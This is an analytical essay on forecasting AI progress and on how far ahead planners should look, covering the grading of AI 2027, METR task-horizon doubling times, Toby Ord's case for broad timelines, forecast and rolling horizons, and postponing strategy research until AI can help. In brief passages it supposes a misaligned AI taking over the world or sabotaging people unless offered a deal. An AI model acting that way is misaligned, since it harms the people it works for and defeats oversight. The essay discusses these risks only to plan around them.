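Even a constant error in pace makes later dates less accurate than earlier ones. AI 2027, published in April 2025, predicted a takeoff from the beginning to the end of 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, takeoff would begin after about 32 months, around the end of 2027, and finish after about 51 months, in mid-2029. It would therefore start 11 months late and finish 18 months late. At 75 percent, it would run from about August 2027 to December 2028. The authors expected growth in computing power and staff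 to slow down, and so arrived at mid-2028 to mid-2030.

This grading covers only about the first nine months of the story, so it can't test the part set in 2027, where the trends change. It also leaves out some of the most important claims. One commenter pointed out that nobody can yet check a claim that a model is aligned the way they can check a revenue figure.

AI 2027 generally predicted faster progress than occurred, but respondents to a survey of AI forecasters underestimated progress in some areas. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on 421 people who made one-year forecasts for the end of 2025. Most of those with AI experience had five years or less, and half of all respondents expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030. The median forecast was almost exact on two of five benchmarks, which covered machine-learning research and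 hard mathematics. It was 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, 13 points too low on ordinary computer use, and 20 points too low on cybersecurity.

Respondents did worse on effects outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure explains some of the error, but even a tripling from the correct one would have given only about $19 billion. They also gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high, and it did. One event does not prove a forecast wrong, but many respondents had reasoned that AI would give non-experts little real help with such weapons, whereas OpenAI judged that it could help them. In a post on Planned Obsolescence, one participant scored their own answers and found they had been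 somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well on one-year forecasts as those who expected them later, so a good one-year record does not yet show whose 10-year forecast to believe. People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about whether high scores mean that AI can take over research.

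### Small errors in growth rates

A forecast can also get most of its inputs right and still fail because one growth rate is wrong. Cotra estimated when AI would transform the world by projecting companies' spending, the price of computing power and the rate at which algorithms improve. According to a later review, quoted in a comment on a forum copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, she came close on spending and computing prices, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30 percent a year, and they improved by 200 percent. At those rates, the true value would be 2.3 times her estimate after one year and about 65 times after five. She based the 30 percent figure mainly on research on a single task where the easy gains had already been made, and had said she was least sure of this input.

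The same problem affects current forecasts based on METR's task horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024 and about 196 days for the period since 2019. Later readings by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute come to about four months, the institute's using a stricter standard of 80 percent success. If a horizon doubles every d days, then after t days it has grown by a factor of

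2^(t/d).

| Doubling time | Growth after one year | Growth after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 17 times | About 5,000 times |
| About 4 months | 8 times | About 500 times |
| 196 days | 3.6 times | 48 times |

The fastest reading is nearly 5 times the slowest after one year and about 105 times after three, because the ratio between them multiplies by nearly 5 every year. None of the three readings allows for a change in the trend, such as a takeoff.

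The disagreement looks smaller when expressed in dates. Suppose a model has a horizon of 16 hours, and a planner wants to know when one will reach 2,000 hours, about a working year. That requires seven doublings, which take about 1.7 years on the fastest estimate and 3.7 on the slowest. For any target, the slowest estimate puts the date 2.2 times as far away as the fastest. It is therefore easier to predict when a capability will arrive than to predict what AI will be able to do in a particular year, as a detailed scenario of 2030 must.

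More data may not settle which rate is right. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In its grading, the AI Futures Project found that progress on METR's stricter 80 percent horizon was 1.04 times as fast as one AI 2027 projection and 0.66 times as fast as another, which the group had originally published in a graph that contained an error.

### Chains of steps

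Even with the right growth rates, a detailed scenario depends on a chain of events and comes true only if all of them happen. If ten steps are independent and each has an 80 percent chance, the chance of all ten is

0.8^10 ≈ 11 percent.

A scenario with ten steps, each 90 percent likely if the earlier ones happen, has only about a 35 percent chance of happening in full. *The promises and pitfalls of long-term forecasting* makes a similar point about the long-range questions in a forecasting tournament. Each extra year adds more conditions that could change the result, so many of the answers were closer to "opinion polls" than to predictions.

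People who write detailed scenarios know that each added detail makes a scenario less likely. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, explains that a vague statement is more likely to be true, but that working through a specific case in detail can be valuable even if the case is unlikely. His team tried to make the story as plausible as it could be at that level of detail. Readers may still find a detailed story more convincing than a vague one, even though it is less likely.

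The chain argument is weaker against a general outcome, because several paths can lead to it. AI might come to automate AI research through better coding agents, through an entirely new training method or through much larger training runs. If each path had a 35 percent chance and they were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be

1 − 0.65^3 ≈ 73 percent.

More time can also make an outcome more likely. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1 percent chance of nuclear war each year, which becomes a 63 percent chance over a century if the annual risk stays the same. A forecaster could then be fairly confident that a war would happen but have almost no idea when or how.

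The steps in a chain may also depend on each other. Suppose automating research is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, each of the ten steps has a 98 percent chance of happening, and if it is hard, each has a 62 percent chance. Each step on its own still has an 80 percent chance, but the chance of all ten rises from 11 to 41 percent, because success at the first few steps is evidence that automation is easy. Multiplying the chances is correct only if each one is the chance of that step given that the earlier steps have happened.

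Dependence has the opposite effect on alternative paths. If all three paths to automated research need the same scarce chips, a shortage could block them together. If they always succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one succeeds stays at 35 percent instead of rising to 73. So pointing to several paths is a strong reply only if the paths can fail for different reasons.

A plan that needs every guess in a chain to be right can still be worth carrying out, even if the whole chain is unlikely to hold. Treaty-verification equipment, for example, depends on three guesses, about rival governments, data centres and AI's own effect on verification. If each guess had a 70 percent chance of being right and they were independent, the equipment would be useful in about 34 percent of futures. That is much lower than 70 percent, but far above the 2 percent that would justify the programme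 in the earlier example.

Writing out the steps also shows where people disagree even when their final estimates match. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 who both give an 18 percent chance of a nuclear-armed North Korea by 2007. One thinks the state has only a 20 percent chance of surviving, but a 90 percent chance of getting the bomb if it does. The other thinks it has a 90 percent chance of surviving, but only a 20 percent chance of getting the bomb if it does. If both learned that the state would survive, the first would raise the estimate to 90 percent and the second only to 20. Two planners who agree about the chance of takeoff may likewise need to watch for different signposts.

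### The case for wide date ranges

Given this uncertainty, the philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that planners should stop choosing between short and long timelines and spread their probabilities over a wide range of dates. He is forecasting transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Writing in 2026, he gives a median of 2038 and an 80 percent range of 3 to 100 years away.

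Ord gives two reasons for a wide range. First, well-informed people disagree, and someone with a narrow range must assume that most of them are wrong. Second, many of these people have wide ranges themselves. Kokotajlo, for example, is known for short timelines. His most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2028, but he gives only a 27 percent chance that it will arrive by then. His median is 2030, and his 80 percent range runs from 2027 to after 2050. Most people who heard only "2030" would think he meant within a year or so of that date.

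The forecasts below differ partly because they concern different events, but the spread would be wide even without that.

| Forecaster | Event | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, early 2025 | AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything | 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030 |
| Kokotajlo, spring 2026 | A company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI | Mid-2028 |
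| Kokotajlo, as reported by Ord | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
| Metaculus, a forecasting site, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Ord, 2026 | Transformative AI | 2038 |
| Ege Erdil, co-founder of Epoch AI, as reported by Ord | Full automation of remote work | 2045 |

Forecasters also change their minds quickly. Ord notes that the average forecast on Metaculus went from about 50 years away to about 5 in five years. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's date for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. The group's next update brought its dates slightly closer again, although the same forecasters had moved their dates later during 2025. A plan tied to any one of these dates would have needed rewriting within months.

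One objection to Ord's first argument is that disagreement justifies a wide range only if the people who disagree are about equally reliable, and some may have better evidence. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, for instance, gave Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 only about a 6 percent chance, although Anthropic knew far more about its own models. But the forecasting survey for 2025 found little difference in accuracy between people with short and long timelines, so it is hard to say in advance whom to discount. Another objection is that Ord wrote before METR's October assessment of research at Anthropic. Planners who take that assessment seriously have reason to move some probability to the next few years, but less reason to rule out later ones, since METR's view covered only the next 12 months.

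Waiting for more data may not help either. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should narrow its forecast for automated coding. One of the forecasters replied that it should on average, but that the range might widen if progress looked slower than expected. The remaining probability would then be spread over later years, when the group expects computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, so each step takes longer.

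When the range of possible dates is wide, Ord recommends giving early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it, while also starting some projects that take years to have an effect. A book takes about five years, for example, and Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at about 20 percent, so a book keeps about 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have. He warns that officials might choose whichever date suits them because the experts cannot rule it out, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. They might also wait for certainty, which will probably come too late for anything but a hurried reaction.

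The same calculation applies to a treaty-verification programme that starts in December 2026 and takes three years. Under Ord's forecast, it would have roughly an 80 to 90 percent chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives. Under Kokotajlo's, it would have slightly more than an even chance of finishing before AI matches top experts. Their median dates are eight years apart, but the programme would be more likely than not to finish in time under either forecast.

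## Does planning theory say how far ahead a plan must look?

A government could start the verification programme without first deciding whether Ord's or Kokotajlo's forecast was right. Operations researchers, who use mathematics to study how to run factories, warehouses and similar systems, have worked on a general version of this problem since the 1950s. They ask when people can make today's decision well without knowing the distant future.

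### Forecast horizons

A forecast horizon is a period long enough that no information about what happens after it would change the best first decision. Only the first decision has to meet this condition, because the planner can make the others later, with more information.

Suppose a factory is deciding how much to produce today. Demand in two years matters only if it might be worth making goods now and storing them until then. If storage costs too much for that, the factory can ignore that demand, however large it turns out to be.

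In symbols, let φ be a full description of the future, such as costs and demand in every period, and let V(a, φ) be the best total result that is still possible after a first decision a. T is a forecast horizon if, for every φ, there is a first decision a* for which

V(a*, φ′) ≥ V(a, φ′)

for every alternative a and every future φ′ that matches φ up to T.

Ghate and Smith, in *Optimal Backlogging Over an Infinite Horizon*, give a formula for how far ahead a factory that can store goods or deliver them late must forecast demand. Let α be the value today of one unit of money received tomorrow, c the lowest possible cost of producing one more item today, C the highest possible cost of producing one more item on any day, and s the lowest cost of storing an item for a day. The shortest forecast horizon is the smallest whole number of days greater than

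log_α [ ((1 − α)c + s) / ((1 − α)C + s) ].

For example, if the interest rate is 10 percent a year, production costs can at most double (C = 2c), and storing an item for a day costs 0.1 percent of c, the forecast horizon is 711 days. If storage costs 1 percent of c a day, the horizon is 97 days. The factory can work this out before making any forecasts, but only because it knows the limits on its future costs. As C rises, the horizon grows without limit.

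Forecast horizons are often short. In *Minimal Forecast Horizons and a New Planning Procedure*, Federgruen and Tzur generated 435 problems about when a business should place orders if each order has a fixed cost. The forecast horizon typically covered only two or three orders, and it tended to be shorter when conditions varied more. The median horizon was 34 periods when the fixed cost ranged from 475 to 525, and 19 when it ranged from 1 to 1,000. An unusually cheap period is a good time to order regardless of what happens later, so the business can plan up to that period and ignore the rest.

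In these problems, the business knows every cost up to the horizon exactly, so it can see the cheap period coming. Variation that nobody can foresee would not help in the same way, so a turbulent takeoff does not necessarily call for short plans.

Some problems may have no forecast horizon. *Solution and Forecast Horizons for Infinite Horizon Nonhomogeneous Markov Decision Processes* (Cheevaprawatdomrong, Schochetman and colleagues, 2005) describes an owner who receives an offer for an asset in every period and cannot undo a sale. Suppose each offer is equally likely to be 1 or 2, keeping the asset costs 0.35 per period, and money loses 10 percent of its value for each period the owner waits. An owner who turns down an offer of 1 pays 0.35 and can expect 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 from selling in the next period, which leaves exactly 1, so selling and waiting are equally good.

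A slightly lower holding cost at some later date would make waiting better, however far ahead this owner has looked. Cheevaprawatdomrong and colleagues conclude that the first decision depends on the whole infinite forecast. With these numbers, though, learning more about the distant future can only weaken the case for selling. If holding costs turn out to rise, an owner who waited can still sell before they do, and loses nothing on average. Waiting is therefore safe without a forecast, but no finite forecast can show that selling is safe, because a sale can't be reversed.

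### Rolling-horizon planning

Most organisations plan for a fixed number of periods without looking for a forecast horizon. They carry out the first step, then plan again for the same number of periods from their new position. This is called rolling-horizon planning, and a company does it when it rewrites its five-year plan every year.

At time t, the planner is in a situation s_t and chooses actions for the next T periods to maximise the expected value of

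r_t + γ r_(t+1) + … + γ^(T−1) r_(t+T−1) + γ^T W(s_(t+T)).

Here r is the reward in each period, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. W is the terminal value, which stands for everything after the plan ends, given the planner's situation at that point. The planner carries out only the action for time t, sees what happens, and repeats the calculation.

A planner who sets W to zero acts as if the world ended at T. A factory run this way would let its stock run out and skip maintenance near the end of the plan. Planning again each year does not always correct this. A government with a two-year horizon would reject the three-year verification programme every year, because most of the cost comes within two years and all of the benefit comes later. Giving a partly built programme a terminal value would solve the problem without lengthening the plan. Sethi and Sorger's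 *A Theory of Rolling Horizon Decision Making* describes simulations by McClain and Thomas which suggested that good terminal conditions might be worth more than forecasts for additional periods.

Setting a terminal value still requires some view of what happens after the plan ends. For example, someone has to judge whether a country would be better off in 2030 with working verification equipment or with the money it cost. Leaving later questions to AI systems does not remove the need for such judgments, because people must still decide what position to leave those systems in.

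Sethi and Sorger think organisations use rolling horizons largely because forecasts are expensive, unreliable or both, especially for the distant future. In their example, a factory can buy exact forecasts of demand one period at a time. If it learns that demand in the first period will be high, it should stop buying forecasts and produce as much as it can. If demand will be low, it should buy a forecast for the second period too, and sometimes the third. So the best horizon depends on what the factory has already learned.

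How far ahead to plan can also depend on the subject. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes software that learned more efficiently by planning further ahead in situations where its model of the world was more accurate. People could do the same. Tetlock's forecasters could see further ahead on nuclear weapons than on borders, and someone planning for takeoff might similarly look further ahead on data centre construction than on treaty politics.

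### When a shorter horizon gives better decisions

With perfect information, looking too far ahead wastes effort but does no harm. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling across Data Uncertainty, Battery Design* (2026) defines the effective planning horizon as the point at which more information about the future stops adding profit, and distinguishes it from the best horizon under uncertainty. If the planner's model is wrong, looking further ahead can lead to worse decisions.

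Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, proved a result about this. They consider a planner who knows every state the world can be in, every available action and the reward for each action in each state. The planner does not know how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and estimates this from n observations of every action in every state. The planner then chooses the policy (a rule giving an action for each state) that looks best under a discount factor γ, which may be lower than the true discount factor Γ. The loss is how much worse this policy does in the real world than the best possible one, judged with Γ and from whichever starting state makes the gap largest. With probability at least 1 − δ,

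loss ≤ R(Γ − γ) / [(1 − Γ)(1 − γ)] + [2R / (1 − γ)²] × √[ln(2SAΠ/δ) / 2n].

R is the largest possible reward in one step, S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and Π is the number of policies that could be best at γ for at least one possible set of the unknown probabilities.

The bound is easier to read in terms of horizons. A discount factor of γ corresponds roughly to a planning horizon of H = 1/(1 − γ) steps, so 0.9 means about 10 steps. If L = 1/(1 − Γ) is the true horizon, the bound becomes

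loss ≤ R(L − H) + 2RH² × √[ln(2SAΠ/δ) / 2n].

The planner can lose at most R(L − H) by ignoring the future beyond H. This term falls by R with each step added to the horizon and reaches zero when H equals L. The rest of the bound, which comes from errors in the model, grows at least as fast as the square of H and shrinks with the square root of the number of observations.

Model error grows with the horizon, partly because mistakes build up over more steps and partly because more policies can look best. At γ = 0, barring ties, the only policy that can be best is to take the largest immediate reward in every state. A problem with 10 states and 2 actions has 1,024 policies, and at least 256 of them could be best as γ approaches 1. Having more candidates increases the risk of overfitting, where a policy looks good only because of a quirk in the data.

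The trade-off is easier to see with invented numbers. Suppose the loss is

100 × 0.8^H + cH²,

where 100 × 0.8^H comes from the ignored future and cH² from model error. In this version the cost of ignoring the future falls by a fifth with each added period, instead of in a straight line. A falling percentage like this is typical of rolling plans with discounting, for which Alden and Smith found that the extra cost shrinks geometrically as the horizon gets longer.

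| Horizon H | Loss from the ignored future | Total loss, c = 1 | Total loss, c = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64.0 | 68.0 | 65.0 |
| 4 | 41.0 | 57.0 | 45.0 |
| 6 | 26.2 | 62.2 | 35.2 |
| 8 | 16.8 | 80.8 | 32.8 |
| 10 | 10.7 | 110.7 | 35.7 |

The best horizon is 4 periods when c = 1 and 8 when c = 0.25. With the worse model (c = 1), a planner who looked 8 periods ahead would lose more than one who looked only 2 ahead. Collecting more data would improve the model slowly. If model error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, as in the bound, cutting c to a quarter takes 16 times as many observations.

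Jiang and colleagues tested their result on 1,000 random problems with 10 states, 2 actions and a true horizon of 100 steps. The planner learned from 5 to 50 short records of random behaviour. On average, the best discount factor was below 0.65, which corresponds to a horizon of less than three steps, and it rose as the planner got more data. They found the same pattern in a much larger problem, where the planner had an accurate model but could only sample some possible futures. A medium planning depth worked best, and the best depth increased as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

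The bound is too loose to use for choosing a horizon. In a problem like those in the experiment, at 95 percent confidence, the planner would need about 11,000 observations of every action in every state before the bound favoured a horizon of 10 steps. Even then, it would guarantee only a loss of no more than 95R, when the largest possible loss is 100R. The bound explains why a shorter horizon can be better, but the evidence that this is often the case comes from experiments.

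Newer experiments support this conclusion. *HaM-World* (2026) tested AI systems that had learned to predict the results of their actions in simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and varied only how far ahead they planned. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, performance on three of the tasks was 8.8 to 85.8 percent worse than at the usual horizon of 6, and planning took several times as much computation.

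It is also hard to tell from short-range accuracy which model to trust for a long plan. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three versions of a predictive model on one navigation task. The version with the most accurate one-step predictions was the worst of the three for long-range planning. Three versions are too few to show why, particularly since they also differed in how much of the past they took into account. But the result resembles the survey of AI forecasters, in which a good one-year record did not show whose ten-year forecast to believe.

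### An option that closes

In the examples so far, each extra period of planning slightly reduces the loss from ignoring what comes later. The effect can be very different when the plan involves a single irreversible choice.

Suppose option A pays 10 now but closes off a later opportunity. Option B pays 6 now and keeps the opportunity open. In period 6, the opportunity pays 20 with probability p and otherwise nothing. A planner who stops at period 4 compares 10 with 6 and picks A. One who looks as far as period 6 picks B if

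6 + 20p > 10,

which is true whenever p is greater than 0.2. If p is 0.5, the short plan gives up 6 on average, more than a third of what B is worth.

Extending the plan from period 4 to period 5 gains nothing, but extending it to period 6 changes the decision. Making a new four-period plan each period doesn't help, because the first plan to include period 6 is made in period 3, after choosing A has already closed the opportunity. With a four-period plan, the planner could pick B only by giving the open opportunity a terminal value of more than 4.

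The planner also doesn't need a precise forecast of p. Someone who puts p at 0.3 and someone who puts it at 0.9 should both choose B. Their disagreement matters only if one of them puts p below 0.2. The same is true of the verification programme, where people need to agree only that the chance of a treaty depending on it is above the 2 percent threshold.

Thresholds are less helpful when the stakes are very large. If the later gain were 20,000 instead of 20, B would be better whenever p was above 0.0002. Almost any speculative opportunity could then justify giving up a sure benefit today, and nobody can reliably tell a chance of 0.0002 from one ten times smaller. Errors in the planner's model then matter as much as they did in the longer plans above.

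Keeping an option open can also leave the planner exposed to a danger. For example, a delay in AI development might give researchers time to make it safe but also give an authoritarian rival time to catch up. If B also brought a loss of 20 in period 6 with probability q, it would be the better choice only when p − q was greater than 0.2. The planner would then have to estimate the difference between two uncertain probabilities, which is harder than judging whether one of them exceeds a threshold.

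### Testing the theory on takeoff

Most of this theory comes from business problems that recur. A factory that orders too much this month, for example, can order less next month. *Forecast, Solution, and Rolling Horizons in Operations Management Problems* (Chand, Hsu and Sethi, 2002) classifies more than 200 papers, most of them about inventory, production, capacity, machine replacement and warehousing.

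*Rolling horizon procedures in nonhomogeneous Markov decision processes* (Alden and Smith, 1992) shows that the error from any fixed rolling horizon goes to zero as the planner's control over the future decreases. Suppose that in each period there is a 20 percent chance that outside events wipe out the effects of today's decision. The chance that those effects last for 10 periods is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent, so ignoring what happens after that makes little difference. In the random problems that Jiang and colleagues used, a mistake also seldom matters for long, because each action can lead to any of five states chosen at random. This probably helps explain why such short horizons did well.

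Some outcomes of takeoff, such as human extinction, would not fade, so for them the 0.8 becomes 1. Adding periods to a plan then does not reduce the loss until the plan is long enough to include the outcome, as with the opportunity in period 6.

The formula for the factory's forecast horizon also needs a maximum for C, the cost of doing later what the factory could have done today. Some preparations may have no such maximum. A government might be able to negotiate limits on AI while several countries are at a similar stage, but find that no offer is good enough once a rival has superintelligence. If so, nobody can name a date after which the future stops mattering to the decision.

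Model error is also a different kind of problem in a takeoff. Jiang and colleagues assume a complete list of states and n observations of each action in each state. Nobody has observed a takeoff, so n is zero, which makes the model-error part of their bound infinite at every horizon. The bound therefore gives no reason to prefer a short plan to a long one. Their practical method of choosing a horizon is to test plans on held-out data, which doesn't exist for a takeoff.

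More data would not necessarily fix a model with missing states. For example, Plan A leaves out a government takeover of AI companies, and better estimates for its branches would not add one. A planner can only set a threshold for a danger or an opportunity that someone has thought of.

Someone who favours short plans could reply that the general lesson still holds, and that people with such a poor model should not rely on its distant predictions. That is a good reason to ignore details such as which company will lead in 2031, but a weaker reason to ignore a broad possibility, such as governments wanting a treaty they cannot verify, because deciding whether to prepare for it takes much less accuracy.

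Rolling-horizon planning also depends on having time to plan again. If takeoff lasted five years, the slow end of the range in AI 2027, a government that revised its plans once a year could do so about five times. If it lasted ten weeks, the fast end, the government could revise them at most once and would have to rely on its initial plan for most or all of the takeoff. It could revise its plans more often, or decide beforehand which signposts should change them, but equipment that takes three years to develop would still have to exist before a ten-week takeoff began.

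Many decisions during takeoff will nevertheless resemble the factory's. A company that decides each month how many people should check its AI-written code can plan a short way ahead and correct its mistakes the next month. But if the company publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies. Before publishing, it needs to consider what people might do with them years later, even if it can judge only whether the chance of serious harm is high enough to make publication a mistake.

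## Can planning stop where AI systems could take over the planning?

In most planning theory, the planner's reasoning never improves. A factory manager who plans again next month will have another month of orders to consider, but will reason about them in the same way. In a takeoff, planners could improve a great deal, because AI systems could do much of the research behind their plans. In February 2026, three AI strategy researchers therefore argued for postponing most questions that can wait for this help, an approach they call "just-in-time".

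### The case for leaving questions until later

Strategy research is the study of which problems AI will cause, which matter most, and what governments, companies and others should do about them. It has far more open questions than researchers. At some point AI will greatly increase the capacity to study these questions, and more people will probably be paying attention to them too. If a question becomes urgent only after that, today's work on it will be a tiny part of the total and could be worth a hundredth as much as it would otherwise. Today's work keeps its value if it informs a decision people will face before then, or makes the help from AI arrive earlier or work better.

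The three researchers define the early period as ending a month or two after the capacity for strategy research reaches 100 times its present level, which leaves a little time for the new capacity to produce results. They guess that this is about five years away, with a range of 1.5 to 15. Counting from February 2026, that means early 2031, with a range of August 2027 to 2041. People may also find it hard to tell when the period has ended, because they can count AI-written strategy papers, but a hundredfold increase in papers may not increase understanding by as much.

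How much happens in the early period depends on when AI gets good at strategy compared with other work. If strategic skill comes late, people may face mass unemployment or AI-assisted weapons with little help from AI in planning their response. They may have few big decisions to make alone if it comes early. The researchers expect the period to end before superintelligence arrives, except in a very abrupt takeoff.

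They do look somewhat further than this, because people need some idea of the position they want to be in when the early period ends. But they stop at a "foresight horizon", which they place roughly where the world economy has grown a hundredfold. They doubt that anyone can reason back reliably from a much stranger world through several eras, each with a vast range of choices. Hundredfold growth would take about 156 years at 3 percent annual growth, about 18 years at 30 percent, and less than seven if the economy doubled every year. In a fast takeoff, the foresight horizon could therefore fall within the 14 years that Plan A covers.

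The approach divides up subjects instead of dropping them altogether:

| Subject | Leave for later | Study now |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A legal system for living with superintelligent agents | Rules for weaker AI that could lead on to later ones |
| Alignment | How to align a superintelligence that appears in a world like today's | Misalignment in earlier systems, and how to make them safe enough for harder work |
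| Coups | How to block coups that only very strong AI would make possible | Nearer-term coups, and precedents that could affect later ones |
| Space | How to divide up galaxies and enforce the division | Useful concepts, and possibly coalitions |
| AI welfare | Exactly how companies should respond to what models report about themselves | Which systems might matter morally, and when they might exist |
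| Deals with AI | What goals would lead a misaligned AI to accept a deal instead of sabotaging people | Whether AI could make deals before people want to offer them |

The researchers would also study which checks and balances will stop working as AI spreads, and which kinds of work people should automate first. Like nearcasting, this approach focuses on a fairly familiar world, but it does not assume the world stays the same until powerful AI arrives.

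For late-stage subjects, they would by default wait unless there is a positive reason to answer a question now. They would still often spend a little time on a first answer, in case they have misjudged what can wait. By this test, the AI Futures Project could have left out Plan A's auctions for galaxies, or at most sketched them.

Another reason to wait is that people understand near problems better than distant ones. Toby Ord called this nearsightedness in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. Someone who spends a decade on one way of making AI safe may discover that another mattered more, or that other researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research on such risks was worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later. He made exceptions for work that corrects a wrong direction, builds skills, increases later resources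 or has to happen in a long sequence of steps. For example, an hour spent recruiting might produce a hundred hours of later work.

That advice assumed there was plenty of time. Ord expected 25 to 35 years to pass before most of the risk from AI arose, and estimated that money would have to be invested for two or three decades to buy twice as much labour. If the early period lasts five years, investments and movements have much less time to grow, so the case for building up resources first is weaker than it was in 2014.

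### How much less is today's research worth?

AI may not provide the expected help in time, and Ord has worked out what this does to the just-in-time argument. Let V be the value of some work today if no large amount of AI research on the question follows. Let p be the chance that AI does at least 100 times as much work on it before anyone needs the answer. Today's work is then worth about

(1 − p)V + pV/100.

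| Chance of timely AI research | Value that today's work keeps | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.5% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10.9% | 9 times |
| 95% | 6.0% | 17 times |
| 99% | 2.0% | 50 times |

At 50 percent, work on a late question keeps about half its value. People are often more than twice as useful on the best topic in one area as on the best topic in another, so halving the value of one will often leave their choice unchanged. At 90 percent, the work keeps only about a tenth of its value, which would change many more choices. Ord concludes that timing should be one factor in choosing what to work on, but shouldn't rule topics out by itself.

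The same reasoning suggests how a whole field should divide its effort. Suppose that returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of the work on a question adds the same amount of value. The value of one more hour is then proportional to 1/x, where x is the work already done. Take an early question with x hours of work and an equally important late one with y hours. Ignoring the little value that remains if the AI research does arrive, the best division makes another hour equally valuable on both:

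1/x = (1 − p)/y, so y = (1 − p)x.

The late question should get half as much work as the early one if p is 50 percent, and a tenth as much if p is 90 percent. If the late question is five times as important, it should get half as much work as the early one even when p is 90 percent.

This rule applies to the total work done so far, so past neglect still matters. If researchers have spent 100 years of labour on the early question and 5 on an equally important late one, then at a 90 percent discount the late question should have had 10, and the next researcher should work on it. With logarithmic returns, importance and past neglect can justify work on a late question if they outweigh the discount, although the just-in-time researchers say that they are not enough.

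The result depends on how quickly returns diminish. If the value of another hour is inversely proportional to the square root of the work already done, the late question should get 25 percent as much work as the early one when p is 50 percent, and 1 percent as much when p is 90 percent. If the value is inversely proportional to the square of the work, the figures are 71 and 32 percent. It is hard to know which curve fits strategy research, so Ord's tenth is better read as an illustration than as a recommended share of work.

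Ord also notes that he compares only two extremes, an overwhelming amount of AI research and none, and that the truth may lie in between. If returns to research are logarithmic and AI does three times as much work as people have done, another hour of human work is worth a quarter of what it would be without AI. If AI were equally likely to do no work, three times as much as people or a hundred times as much, today's work would keep an average of about 42 percent of its value.

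### Futures in which the help does not come

One of the three researchers accepted Ord's arithmetic but thought it was incomplete. If today's work on a late question matters mainly in futures without timely AI help, the researcher argued, people should design the work for those futures and ask how much difference it would make there. Such futures will probably go worse than others, and the researcher was unsure whether that would make extra work unusually valuable or mostly ineffective.

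How much good the work does in futures without timely AI help could matter as much as the probability of getting that help. Suppose the chance of timely help is 90 percent. If a year of work does three times as much good in futures without help as Ord's calculation assumes, it keeps about 31 percent of its value instead of 11. If it does a third as much good, it keeps about 4 percent. Planning for those futures might also change the work itself. A guide to space law for officials with no AI advisers would need to recommend particular rules, while one for future AI researchers might only need to define the problem well. Ord agreed that people should think about these futures separately, but found this easier to do within a project than when choosing between projects.

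People may also be able to make it more likely that AI help arrives in time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI research on a question would be worth 100 if it arrived in time, and that a year of human research is worth 1 if the AI research does not. If both outcomes are equally likely, the year of human research is worth about 0.5 on average. A year spent building better research tools, or getting officials access to them, is worth 2 if it raises the chance of timely AI help by two percentage points. Both sides of the argument thought this kind of work could be important.

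Ord and the researcher disagreed about how high the chance of timely help could be. Ord finds it hard to go above 90 percent for most issues, because people outside AI companies may not have access to the best systems, AI may get good at engineering long before it gets good at philosophy, and people may need the answer early, since new ideas take time to win support. The researcher replied that a takeoff would bring so much progress in so many areas that the chance is above 90 percent for some questions. For example, people before the industrial revolution could reasonably have predicted that humanity would be much better at thinking about space by the time anyone reached the moon.

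This disagreement has large consequences. Raising the chance from 90 to 99 percent cuts the remaining value of today's work by a factor of more than five, whereas raising it from 50 to 59 percent cuts it by less than a fifth. The moon example partly supports the researcher, since governments agreed on the main space treaty in 1967, two years before the first landing. But they had well over a century to develop that capacity after the industrial revolution began. In a fast takeoff, people might get better advice only weeks before they need it.

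In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord said that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion. If so, waiting for AI to take over the planning could still be reasonable, because many of the problems expected late in AI development would also be delayed. Waiting is a mistake if AI becomes dangerous when expected but can't yet give good advice.

The timing of AI adds another reason for caution. Like Ord, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* for giving extra attention to the possibility that AI comes soon. More people will probably work on the later risks, and extra work has diminishing returns.

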